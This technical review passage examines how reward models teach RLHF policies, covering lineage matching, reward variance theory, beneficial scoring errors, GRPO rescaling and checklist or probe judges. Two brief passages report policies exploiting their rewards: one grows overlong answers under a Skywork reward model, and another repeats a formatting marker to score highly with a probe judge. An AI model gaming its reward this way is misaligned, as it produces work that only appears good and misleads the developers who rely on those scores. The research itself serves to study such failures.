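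Researchers would need about 29 reward models to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Testing them with human voters at PPE's level of precision would take around 30,000 votes and 29 training runs. Gold judges remove the need for human votes, but the creative-writing experiments show that a policy can earn a high gold rating with stories that nearly all start the same way.

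## Must the reward model and the policy come from the same model lineage?

The reward model and the policy don't have to come from the same lineage. Researchers have trained policies successfully with reward models from other model families, and in most direct comparisons the unrelated reward models did about as well as the related ones. The main evidence for matching lineages is a PPO experiment by Malik and colleagues, in which reward models built on a close relative of the policy gave much smaller gains than those built on the policy itself. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from one policy and one alternative starting model.

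### The RewardBench 2 experiment

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy from their best-of-n test, with each of 17 reward models. The training prompts came from Tulu's own preference data. They scored each trained policy by averaging its best checkpoint's results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version of Tulu that the Allen Institute had trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

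| Reward model built on | Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

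The nine reward models in the first row all raised the policy's score to about 60, even though their benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting outputs, but they raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One of the models with flipped labels raised it as much as the best of these three.

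Without the flipped-label models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72. There is no clear trend among the nine reward models in the first row. The negative correlation comes from the five that differ from them in starting model or data, so it doesn't show that higher accuracy makes PPO results worse. Switching to the original RewardBench doesn't solve the problem, since the three Llama Instruct-based models scored about 89 on it, while the nine scored between 76 and 86.

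Since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, the mismatch must come from the further training that the Allen Institute and Meta each gave it. But the reward model doesn't need to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine successful reward models started from the finished version of Tulu, a descendant of the policy, and trained the policy just as well.

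Accuracy scores do not reveal this mismatch. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) used the same recipe to build reward models on both models. On RewardBench, the reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 84.2 and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.2.

### Weights, text or prompts?

A reward model and a policy can be related in several ways. They may start from the same weights. The reward model's preference data may contain the policy's own outputs or very similar text, or the prompts that the policy later trains on. Malik and colleagues' runs can partly separate the effects of these relationships, because some of the reward models differ in only one respect. The table shows PPO results for reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data.

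| Preference data | Built on Tulu 3 8B SFT | Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | Not tested |

Changing the reward model's starting model lowers performance by 3 to 6 points. This is evidence that sharing weights with the policy matters, because the other two explanations, unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar policy text, don't account for the drop. The reward models built on Llama Instruct gave poor results even though they were trained on the Tulu data, which contains both the PPO prompts and outputs from Tulu's SFT model.

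Changing the reward model's training data from Tulu to Skywork lowers the score by only 1 to 2 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this loss to unfamiliar prompts, but the answers and labels also differ. Researchers could separate these causes by having Tulu answer Skywork's prompts, labeling the new pairs the same way as the Tulu data, and training another reward model on them. Adding Skywork data to the Tulu data did not hurt the Tulu-based reward model, so the loss seems to come from something the Skywork data lacks.

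*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the 2026 paper about which reward errors harm training, measured the accuracy of 13 reward models on the prompts used to train the policies and on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse at predicting how well the trained policies performed, and the correlation was negative. This shows that shared prompts matter when testing a reward model, but it doesn't show that they matter when fitting one.

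### Other explanations for the gap

Random variation between PPO runs can't explain Malik and colleagues' result. The nine successful runs have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, and the three runs with Llama Instruct reward models fall about 4 to 6 points below their average. But those three reward models all start from the same checkpoint, and two of them also share their data and training settings. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a poor starting point for a reward model used to train this policy, but much weaker evidence that the same is true of other unrelated models.

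The researchers also excluded any reward model with a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into word pieces, because it would have complicated the PPO code. That ruled out the reward models they had built on Qwen. The reward model from a "different lineage" in this experiment is therefore still closely related to the policy.

The KL penalty may have contributed to the gap. Malik and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05, but the strength of a fixed penalty depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, so 0.05 may have suited the Llama Instruct-based models badly if their scores were unusually far apart or close together. The gap remained when the researchers repeated those runs with a penalty of 0.0325. Lowering the penalty by that much is equivalent to increasing the differences between scores by about half, so it would help a reward model whose scores are too close together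 but not one whose scores are too far apart, which would need a higher penalty.

These reward models may also be poor teachers for any policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* partly supports this. It tested 13 reward models, including one that the RewardBench 2 team had built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That model had the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy of the 13, but it was among the four worst teachers for all four policies tested, two of which were Llama models. It still achieved 72% to 94% of the best reward model's gain, depending on the policy. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the Llama Instruct-based models achieved less than 40% of the usual gain. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the two experiments measured quality differently, but general weakness probably explains only part of the shortfall in Malik and colleagues' experiment.

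### Reward models from other families

In an early test across model families, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies from the Llama 3.2 family and from Pythia, an older series of research models. Some policies had received supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, and others were Meta's instruction-tuned models. The researchers put the reward models' scores on the same scale, trained the policies with RLOO, and measured the gain in gold reward, as scored by ArmoRM, a separate reward model. They averaged three runs for each combination of reward model and policy.

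| Reward model | Base family | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | Llama | 90.9 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | Gemma | 88.4 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | Llama | 74.5 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | Gemma | 65.4 |

The best reward model varied from policy to policy, as the paper's theorem predicts can happen, and was not always the most accurate one. For every policy, training with RM-Gemma-2B produced the largest increase in the score assigned by the reward model used for training, but because of its low accuracy, it did not produce the largest gain in gold reward. The experiment shows that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy, but it doesn't show that lineage is the reason. None of the reward models was related to Pythia.

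The larger experiment in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* allows a more direct comparison, with 13 reward models from five families and four policies from three families (Llama, Qwen and OLMo, the Allen Institute's open family). The researchers trained every policy with every reward model three times, using RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. The table shows the average gain in gold reward for six of the reward models. Gains are comparable only within a column, because the policies started from different levels.

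| Reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 2.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 2.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 2.11 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 2.01 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |

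On average, reward models do only slightly better on policies from their own lineage. Of the 13 reward models, the six Llama-based ones beat the four Qwen-based ones by 4% on the larger Llama policy and 1.5% on the smaller one, while the Qwen-based ones lead by 0.5% on the Qwen policy. Reward models within a single family differ much more. On the larger Llama policy, the gains from Llama-based reward models range from 0.24 to 0.37.

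The two Skywork models allow a cleaner comparison because they come from the same series and are the same size. The Qwen-based one was the better teacher for all four policies, including the two Llama policies. Among the smaller Skywork models, one built on Llama 3.2 1B slightly outperformed two Qwen-based ones on the Qwen policy. In both comparisons, a reward model from a different lineage than the policy sometimes outperformed one from the same lineage.

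The results for GRM-Llama3.2-3B fit a lineage rule better. It was clearly the best teacher for both Llama policies and only eleventh of 13 for OLMo. But it was also the best for the Qwen policy, ahead of all the Qwen-based reward models. The choice of gold reward may partly explain its success, since the gold reward model, ArmoRM, is also built on Llama 3 and may share some of GRM's errors.

All 13 reward models improved the OLMo policy, although none was built on OLMo. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward improved it the most, by a narrow margin, but made the smaller Llama policy and the Qwen policy much worse. Lineage can't explain the difference, because this reward model was unrelated to all three policies. Testing it only on OLMo would not have revealed the harm to the other two.

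### The same Tulu policy, with a different result

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) provides the closest check on Malik and colleagues' finding, because it uses the same starting policy. The researchers used GRPO and multilingual prompts to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models, including several with other tokenizers. On a scale of 1 to 10, GPT-4o then rated the trained policies' answers to two sets of open-ended questions, BLEnD and OMGEval, which cover different languages and cultures.

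| Reward model | Built on | BLEnD | OMGEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 5.12 | 7.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.98 | 7.04 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Gemma 2 27B | 4.81 | 6.87 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B | 4.41 | 6.42 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-RM-RB2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | 4.27 | 6.24 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 4.05 | 4.07 |

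The reward model built on the policy itself ranked in the middle. The best one was built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose 8B version had worked very badly as a starting point in the PPO experiment. Size probably helped both the 70B reward model and the Gemma-based one. Size can't explain why the reward model built on Qwen3 8B did slightly better than the one built on Tulu, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

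A reward model's skill at the task predicted the policies' results better than its lineage did. The researchers built a benchmark, CARB, in which a reward model must pick the culturally appropriate answer from four. Scores on CARB accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results, compared with less than 10% for scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench.

The two Tulu experiments differ in prompts, tests and training algorithm, so it is hard to say why they disagree. The algorithm may be part of the reason. GRPO takes each answer's score, subtracts the average for answers to the same prompt, and divides by their standard deviation, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect as scores of 10, 20 and 30. This makes the balance between reward and KL penalty much less dependent on a reward model's scale. If an unsuitable scale caused some of the loss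 under PPO, GRPO would have removed that part of the loss. Repeating Malik and colleagues' runs with all the reward models' scores on a common scale could test this.

### Judges that follow a checklist

Lineage may matter even less when a generative judge applies written criteria. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen2.5-32B policy with GRPO and a separate checklist for each prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share met. Prompt-specific criteria make up 70% of the reward, and general ones, such as not inventing facts, make up the rest.

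The researchers kept the prompts, checklists and training settings fixed and changed only the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated the resulting policies on the two parts of Arena-Hard and on PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal reasoning.

| Judge during training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
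| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

All three judges produced similar policies. The policy trained with Claude as judge gained no visible advantage from also being evaluated by Claude, and it scored the lowest of the three on both parts of Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliable use of the criteria matters more than its general ability. They also noticed that Claude rewarded longer answers, so more of that policy's answers reached the length limit.

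The test is weaker evidence about judges that rely on their own preferences. Qwen3-235B wrote the checklists for all three runs, so the policy learned many of the same goals whichever judge scored its answers. The researchers based the checklists partly on what the Qwen policy's answers lacked, but the checklists also helped a different policy. Training GLM-4.5-Air on the same prompts and checklists raised its score from 58.8 to 63.6 on hard prompts and from 40.2 to 51.6 on creative writing.

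An ordinary reward model did worse in the same project. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Qwen policy with a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, its answers grew so long that its score on hard prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. Adding a length penalty raised that score to 71.4, but the creative writing score still fell from 51.6 to 42.3. A reward model from the policy's own lineage could fail in the same way if it overrates length.

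Some researchers deliberately choose unrelated models. The main experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a Qwen policy, a Gemma model to evaluate features of the policy's answers, and a Gemini model to judge the final results. This is meant to keep the judge separate from the reward and to reduce any bias towards a model's own family, which could pull the policy towards the reward model's style during training.

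### Reusing a reward model across languages

If a reward model needs to have seen text like the policy's, it should struggle when the policy writes in another language. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reuse Your Rewards* by training reward models on human ratings in one language and applying them to policies that wrote in another. The reward models and policies shared a multilingual base model, which was Google's mT5-XL for summaries in six languages and a small version of PaLM 2 for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian. The researchers used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n for the summaries, but relied on best-of-n for the dialogue because reinforcement learning worked poorly on that data.

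The method worked in most cases. In the best language pairs, human judges preferred its outputs to those of the starting policy more than 70% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, a larger PaLM 2 model compared outputs for all 30 pairs of different languages, and the average win rate was 58.8%. Wu and colleagues also tried translating the preference data and training a new reward model in the policy's language, which took more work and had a slightly lower win rate of 57.5%.

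Sometimes a reward model from another language did better than one from the policy's own language. The researchers suggest that a reward model can learn to overrate particular words. A policy that writes in the same language can exploit this by using those words more often, while a policy in another language rarely produces them. As a check, they predicted the reward models' scores from word counts alone, which explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. This difference fits the explanation but is too small to support it strongly.

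These results show that a reward model can be useful on text very different from its training data, even in another language, when it shares a pretrained model with the policy. They don't show what would happen with an unrelated base model. They also make Malik and colleagues' result more puzzling, because reuse failed there between two chat models in the same language, even though the Llama Instruct-based reward models shared a pretrained model with the Tulu policy.

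### Most public reward models share a few bases

If a reward model and policy had to share a lineage, many developers would have no public reward model to reuse. Ahrabian and colleagues report that more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were based on Llama 3 models. RewardBench 2 was similarly concentrated at first. Malik and colleagues list 21 leading entries, 16 of which have names that identify an openly available base model. Nine of those are Llama models, four are Gemma and three are Qwen. A developer with an OLMo, GLM or Apertus policy would find no closely related model on the list.

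Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters and compared models of similar size. Those built on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 consistently ranked responses more accurately than those built on the popular Llama models. Replacing Llama 3 with the best alternative improved the RewardBench score by 3 to 14%. The researchers measured only ranking accuracy, so their results don't show which base would produce the best reward model for training policies.

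Evidence about lineage is limited because Llama is the only family with enough public reward models for a detailed comparison, and the gold reward in the largest cross-family test is also Llama-based. No experiment has yet trained policies from several families using reward models that differ only in whether they were built on the policy being trained.

Until someone runs that experiment, Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse a successful reward model's training recipe instead of its weights. A developer would train a new reward model from the policy's own checkpoint on the same public preference data. This takes more compute than downloading a finished reward model but requires no new human judgements.

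## Why can an accurate reward model be a poor teacher for a given policy?

An accurate reward model can be a poor teacher because accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart they are. If a policy's typical outputs all score nearly the same, training changes the policy very slowly, even if the reward model ranks those outputs perfectly. The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that trains one policy quickly can leave another almost unchanged. Proofs support these claims for simplified policies. Experiments with language models are consistent with them, but the effect of spread is hard to separate from that of other properties, such as accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

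### How the spread of scores affects training

Razin and colleagues measure the spread with reward variance. For a prompt x, it is the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's mean score:

Var = E[(r(x, y) − m(x))²],

where y is an output sampled from the policy and m(x) is the mean score of such outputs. This equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent samples. An output that the policy almost never writes hardly affects it. The free constant C(x) doesn't affect it either, because it shifts every score and the mean by the same amount. Tripling all the scores multiplies the variance by nine, so reward models are comparable only after researchers put their scores on a common scale.

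To see why spread matters, take a policy that stores a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible output. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, and a higher logit means a more likely output. Without a KL penalty, policy-gradient training changes each logit at a rate of

(probability of the output) × (its score − the mean score).

The gradient for each output's logit is the output's probability multiplied by the difference between its score and the policy's mean score. Outputs that score above the mean therefore become more likely relative to those that score below it. When the scores vary little under the policy, all the likely outputs score close to the mean, so their logits barely change. A rare output may score far from the mean, but its logit also changes little because its probability is low. The absolute values of these gradients add up to the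 average distance from the mean score, which can't exceed the square root of the reward variance.

In a real language model, outputs share parameters, and the limit on the gradient is looser. Razin and colleagues derive this limit by separating outputs that score within a distance c of the mean from those further away. Outputs near the mean contribute at most an amount proportional to c. Distant outputs contribute little because, by Chebyshev's inequality, their total probability is at most Var/c². The two contributions balance when c is about the cube root of the variance, so the gradient is at most proportional to that cube root.

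### Two policies, one reward model

Suppose a reward model ranks four possible outputs correctly. Policy P writes only the two best, and policy Q only the two worst.

| Output | Score | Probability under P | Probability under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 50% | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Reward variance | | 0.16 | 0.000625 |

P's mean score is 0.5, and both of its outputs score 0.4 away from that mean, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. Q's mean is 0.025, and both of its outputs score 0.025 away from it, so its variance is 256 times smaller. The high score for A doesn't help Q, because Q never writes A.

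The general limit for language models uses the cube root of the variance. By that limit alone, Q's minimum training time is about 6.3 times P's, with everything else equal. If each output has its own logit, the formula above gives the actual slowdown. The initial changes to the logits are 0.2 in size for P and 0.0125 for Q, and Q takes 16 times as long to go from producing its better output half the time to 90% of the time.

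A KL penalty also limits how far Q can improve. Rafailov and colleagues derived a formula for the best policy under a penalty of weight λ, and it implies that the odds of the better output grow by a factor of e^(gap/λ). With λ = 0.05 and even starting odds, P's gap of 0.8 allows odds of about nine million to one in favour of A. Q's gap of 0.05 allows only 2.7 to one, so Q would write C at most 73% of the time, however long it trained.

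Best-of-n works equally well for both policies. With four samples, 94% of batches contain the policy's better output, and the reward model always picks it when it is present.

### What the theorems establish

Razin and colleagues prove three results about how long training takes to raise the policy's average true reward by a chosen amount. All three assume exact gradients, calculated over every possible output, and extremely small training steps. Real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs.

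The most general result covers any policy that writes one token at a time and uses softmax to choose it. The time needed is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts and the variance is that of the starting policy. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof therefore also shows that when the reward variance is low, it can only rise slowly. The result holds with or without a KL penalty.

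This bound shows how time scales with variance, but it doesn't predict the length of a training run, because its constant divides by eight times the square of the maximum output length, which is over two million for outputs of 512 tokens. Low variance guarantees slow progress, but a reward model that scored outputs at random could have high variance and still teach the policy nothing useful.

The other two results assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every output to every prompt, as in the example above. One of them is that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while an almost completely inaccurate one can raise it quickly. The slow model ranks all the outputs correctly but gives them nearly identical scores. The fast model gives the top score to a single good output and ranks nearly all the other pairs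 wrongly. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy could be as low as 0.2%. If the KL penalty is small, the training time with the fast model is at most proportional to 1 divided by the starting probability of the good output, so training is sure to be quick only if the policy already writes that output fairly often.

A developer could stretch squeezed scores out again, but putting reward models on a common overall scale would not reveal the problem if the slow reward model instead gave a high score to an output that the policy rarely writes. Its scores would then cover a wide range overall but barely differ on the policy's usual outputs, as happens with policy Q.

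The theorem shows that, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. It doesn't show how often each happens, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are bad teachers in general.

The last result shows that no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. For some pairs of reward models, there are two groups of starting policies where the first reward model trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, and the second reward model does the reverse. In the proof, each reward model gives the top score to a different good output and the lowest score to everything else. Policies in each group often write the output scored highest by the reward model that trains them quickly, and almost never write the other good output. All the starting policies have the same average true reward, so differences in starting quality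 don't explain the difference in speed.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy, Pythia-2.8B, that they had first fine-tuned on example answers. They started five reward models from the policy's weights and fitted each to about 33,000 preference pairs. The reward models differed in the share of prompts for which the policy had written both answers: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. ArmoRM labelled every pair and again served as the gold reward.

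The researchers also made an artificial sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together while keeping their order. They then trained the policy with RLOO on about 8,300 other prompts, using each of the six reward models and, for comparison, ArmoRM. Each run lasted six passes through the prompts, and they repeated it three times.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
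|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Artificial, low variance | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The reward model with no on-policy pairs most resembles a reused one, because it was trained only on other models' outputs. It was the most accurate of the five on those outputs and would score highest on an ordinary benchmark. But it was the least accurate on the policy's own outputs, and the variance of its rewards was half that of the reward model trained only on the policy's outputs. Since all five started from the same weights, the difference came from the training data alone.

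The next table shows how closely each property tracked the improvement after one pass through the prompts.

| Property | Correlation with gain in the training reward | Correlation with gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 |

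Variance almost completely determined how fast the training reward rose. For the gold reward, the best predictor combined variance with accuracy, which makes sense because a rise in an inaccurate reward is less likely to reflect a real improvement.

The perfectly accurate but artificially compressed reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, training with a learned reward model could raise the gold reward faster than training with the gold reward directly, which had a lower variance than any of the five reward models. But with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could start to fall. With more accurate reward models, the policy also usually had to change less, measured by KL divergence, to reach a given gold reward.

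The correlations are imprecise because they come from only six reward models. The approximate 95% interval is 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and −0.93 to 0.52 for the correlation of −0.51. The artificial reward model also pulls the correlations for accuracy down, because it was designed to have perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can be a better predictor in other sets of reward models.

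Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own outputs have a correlation of 0.999, so comparing these models can't show which property makes a reward model a better teacher. Only the runs with perfect accuracy separate the two. They show that variance matters when accuracy is perfect, but not how much it matters among reward models that a developer might choose between.

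The measured variance also depends on how the scores are scaled. In the main experiment, the researchers divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts. That standard deviation includes differences between prompts, which depend partly on the free constants C(x), so a reward model whose constants vary widely would appear to have low variance within each prompt. To limit this, the researchers trained their reward models with a small added term, proposed by Eisenstein and colleagues, that pulls scores towards zero.

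A follow-up experiment with the smaller Pythia-1B instead divided each reward model's scores by their average spread within prompts. This gives every reward model the same average variance, so the bound on training time should no longer differ between them. Yet the variance before this division still correlated with how much the policy improved. Average spread therefore can't be the whole explanation, and accuracy on the policy's own outputs may explain some of the rest.

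Multiplying all the rewards by a constant did not change the pattern in preliminary tests either. Razin and colleagues suggest that when the true gradient is tiny, an estimate from a few samples is mostly noise, and larger rewards amplify the noise along with the signal. The main findings held with Pythia-1B, with different data for the initial fine-tuning, and with a different gold reward model.

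High variance alone doesn't make a reward model a good teacher either. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, but its low accuracy limited the gold reward in tests of public reward models.

### When a scoring error helps

Ranking accuracy counts all errors equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyzes how individual errors affect training and finds that some are harmless and a few speed it up.

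The beneficial kind involves an output that is mediocre but likely. Suppose a policy writes the best output 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time, and each of 69 bad outputs 1% of the time. The true rewards, taken from the paper's simulations, are 1 for the best output, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for each bad one. The mean reward is −0.44.

The formula for logits gives a rate of increase of 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre output's logit and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best output's. The mediocre output's logit rises about 26 times as fast only because the policy writes that output more often. Since probabilities must sum to one, the best output at first becomes less likely. Soon the policy writes the mediocre output almost every time. The mean reward is then close to 0.8, almost no spread in reward remains, and training stalls.

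If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the mean falls to −0.98, and the best output is the only one above the mean. Its probability rises from the start, and the policy reaches it much sooner than with the true rewards. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

This example also shows a limit of reward variance as a guide. The initial variance is 0.70 under the true rewards and 0.04 under the mistaken ones, but training on the mistaken ones produces the better policy. High initial variance can come mostly from the gap between bad and mediocre outputs, and the policy then learns that difference first.

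The paper sorts errors by their usual effect:

| Error | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A bad output gets a higher score than the best one | Harmful | The policy can learn to write the bad output |
| A bad but likely output gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the policy's starting mean | Benign | The output would not gain probability anyway |
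| An output that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign | It has almost no effect on the gradient |
| A mediocre but likely output gets a low score | Beneficial | The policy doesn't stall on it |

There are exceptions. For example, a score below the mean is harmful if it goes to the best output, because training then does not reinforce that output.

Nearly every row depends on what the policy tends to write, so an error can change category when a developer moves the reward model to a new policy. For example, a reward model may badly overrate a kind of answer that its source policies never wrote. The error is benign if the target policy never writes such answers either, but harmful if it does. This could explain why InternLM2-1.8B-Reward improved an OLMo policy but made a Llama and a Qwen policy much worse. Checking this explanation would require comparing the scores with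 the quality of each policy's outputs. The paper also uses the categories to build a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy.

The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features of each output. The proof that a policy can stall also assumes that the outputs share no features. If the mediocre and best outputs do share features, learning to write the mediocre one can make the best one more likely, so the policy won't necessarily stall. A rough answer and a polished version of it probably share many features. If the features of the two outputs conflict, the policy stalls for longer and may never reach the best output.

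A similar stall can occur in a real language model. In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. But in some cases where one constraint was much easier, partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

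### Does GRPO's rescaling remove the problem?

GRPO solves part of the variance problem by rescaling each prompt's group of scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose policy P's group scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and policy Q's scores 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0. Q's standard deviation is 16 times smaller than P's, but after rescaling both groups become 1, 1, −1 and −1.

But rescaling can't create a difference where all the scores are the same. It also enlarges differences that have nothing to do with quality. And it doesn't stop a mediocre output that the policy is likely to produce from gaining probability faster than a good but rare one, as the two-constraint experiment shows.

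Natural policy gradient is, in theory, a more thorough remedy. It adjusts each update for how the parameters affect the policy's probabilities, and so avoids the nearly flat regions where training slows down. Razin and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter.

#### An accurate judge with nearly identical scores

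*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a case in which training with the most accurate judge produced the worst policy. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on science questions, with four answers per group. As in *QUBRIC*, the reward was the weighted share of checklist items that the answer met.

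Four of the five judges were probes, small classifiers that take the internal activations of a frozen language model and return the probability that an answer meets an item. The fifth was a generative judge that wrote a yes-or-no verdict. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with GPT-4o on stored answers and GPT-4o's grade for the policy that judge trained. Agreement is measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to items met and not met. The last column shows the average standard deviation of the rewards within a group.

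| Judge | Agreement on stored answers | Trained policy's grade | Spread within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.102 |

Training with each judge raised the policy's grade above its initial 0.232. The 8B probe agreed best with GPT-4o on stored answers but trained the weakest of the trained policies. In every group the researchers examined, it gave all four answers a reward above 0.95. The second-best policy was trained by the generative judge, which agreed least with GPT-4o.

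Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe's rewards were too similar for GRPO to learn from. With standard GRPO, the small size of the differences can't alone explain this, because dividing by 0.0005 makes each difference 2,000 times larger, so the updates would be as big as those from any other judge. More likely, differences this small are a poor guide to which answer is better. Comparing these differences with GPT-4o's grades for the same answers would test this.

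The near-identical rewards may also have resulted from the training rather than influenced it. The researchers measured the spread at step 800, when they also graded the policies. By then, the policy had had plenty of time to learn what the 8B probe scored highly. One of its answers kept repeating a formatting marker, and GPT-4o gave it zero. That looks more like a policy exploiting the probe's mistakes than one that learned slowly. Razin's theory concerns the spread at the start of training, which would be easy to measure for all five judges.

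The evidence is also limited. The spread figures come from eight groups per judge, and each judge was used to train only one policy. With 100 test questions, the 95% intervals for the best trained policy (0.573 to 0.708) and the worst (0.432 to 0.575) overlap slightly. The agreement figures come from probes fitted to more labelled answers than the probe used as the main training reward, so they may not describe the training judges exactly.

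#### Tied rewards

When a judge gives several answers the same reward, GRPO assigns them the same advantage. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that have equal rewards, and their uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which every answer has the same reward.

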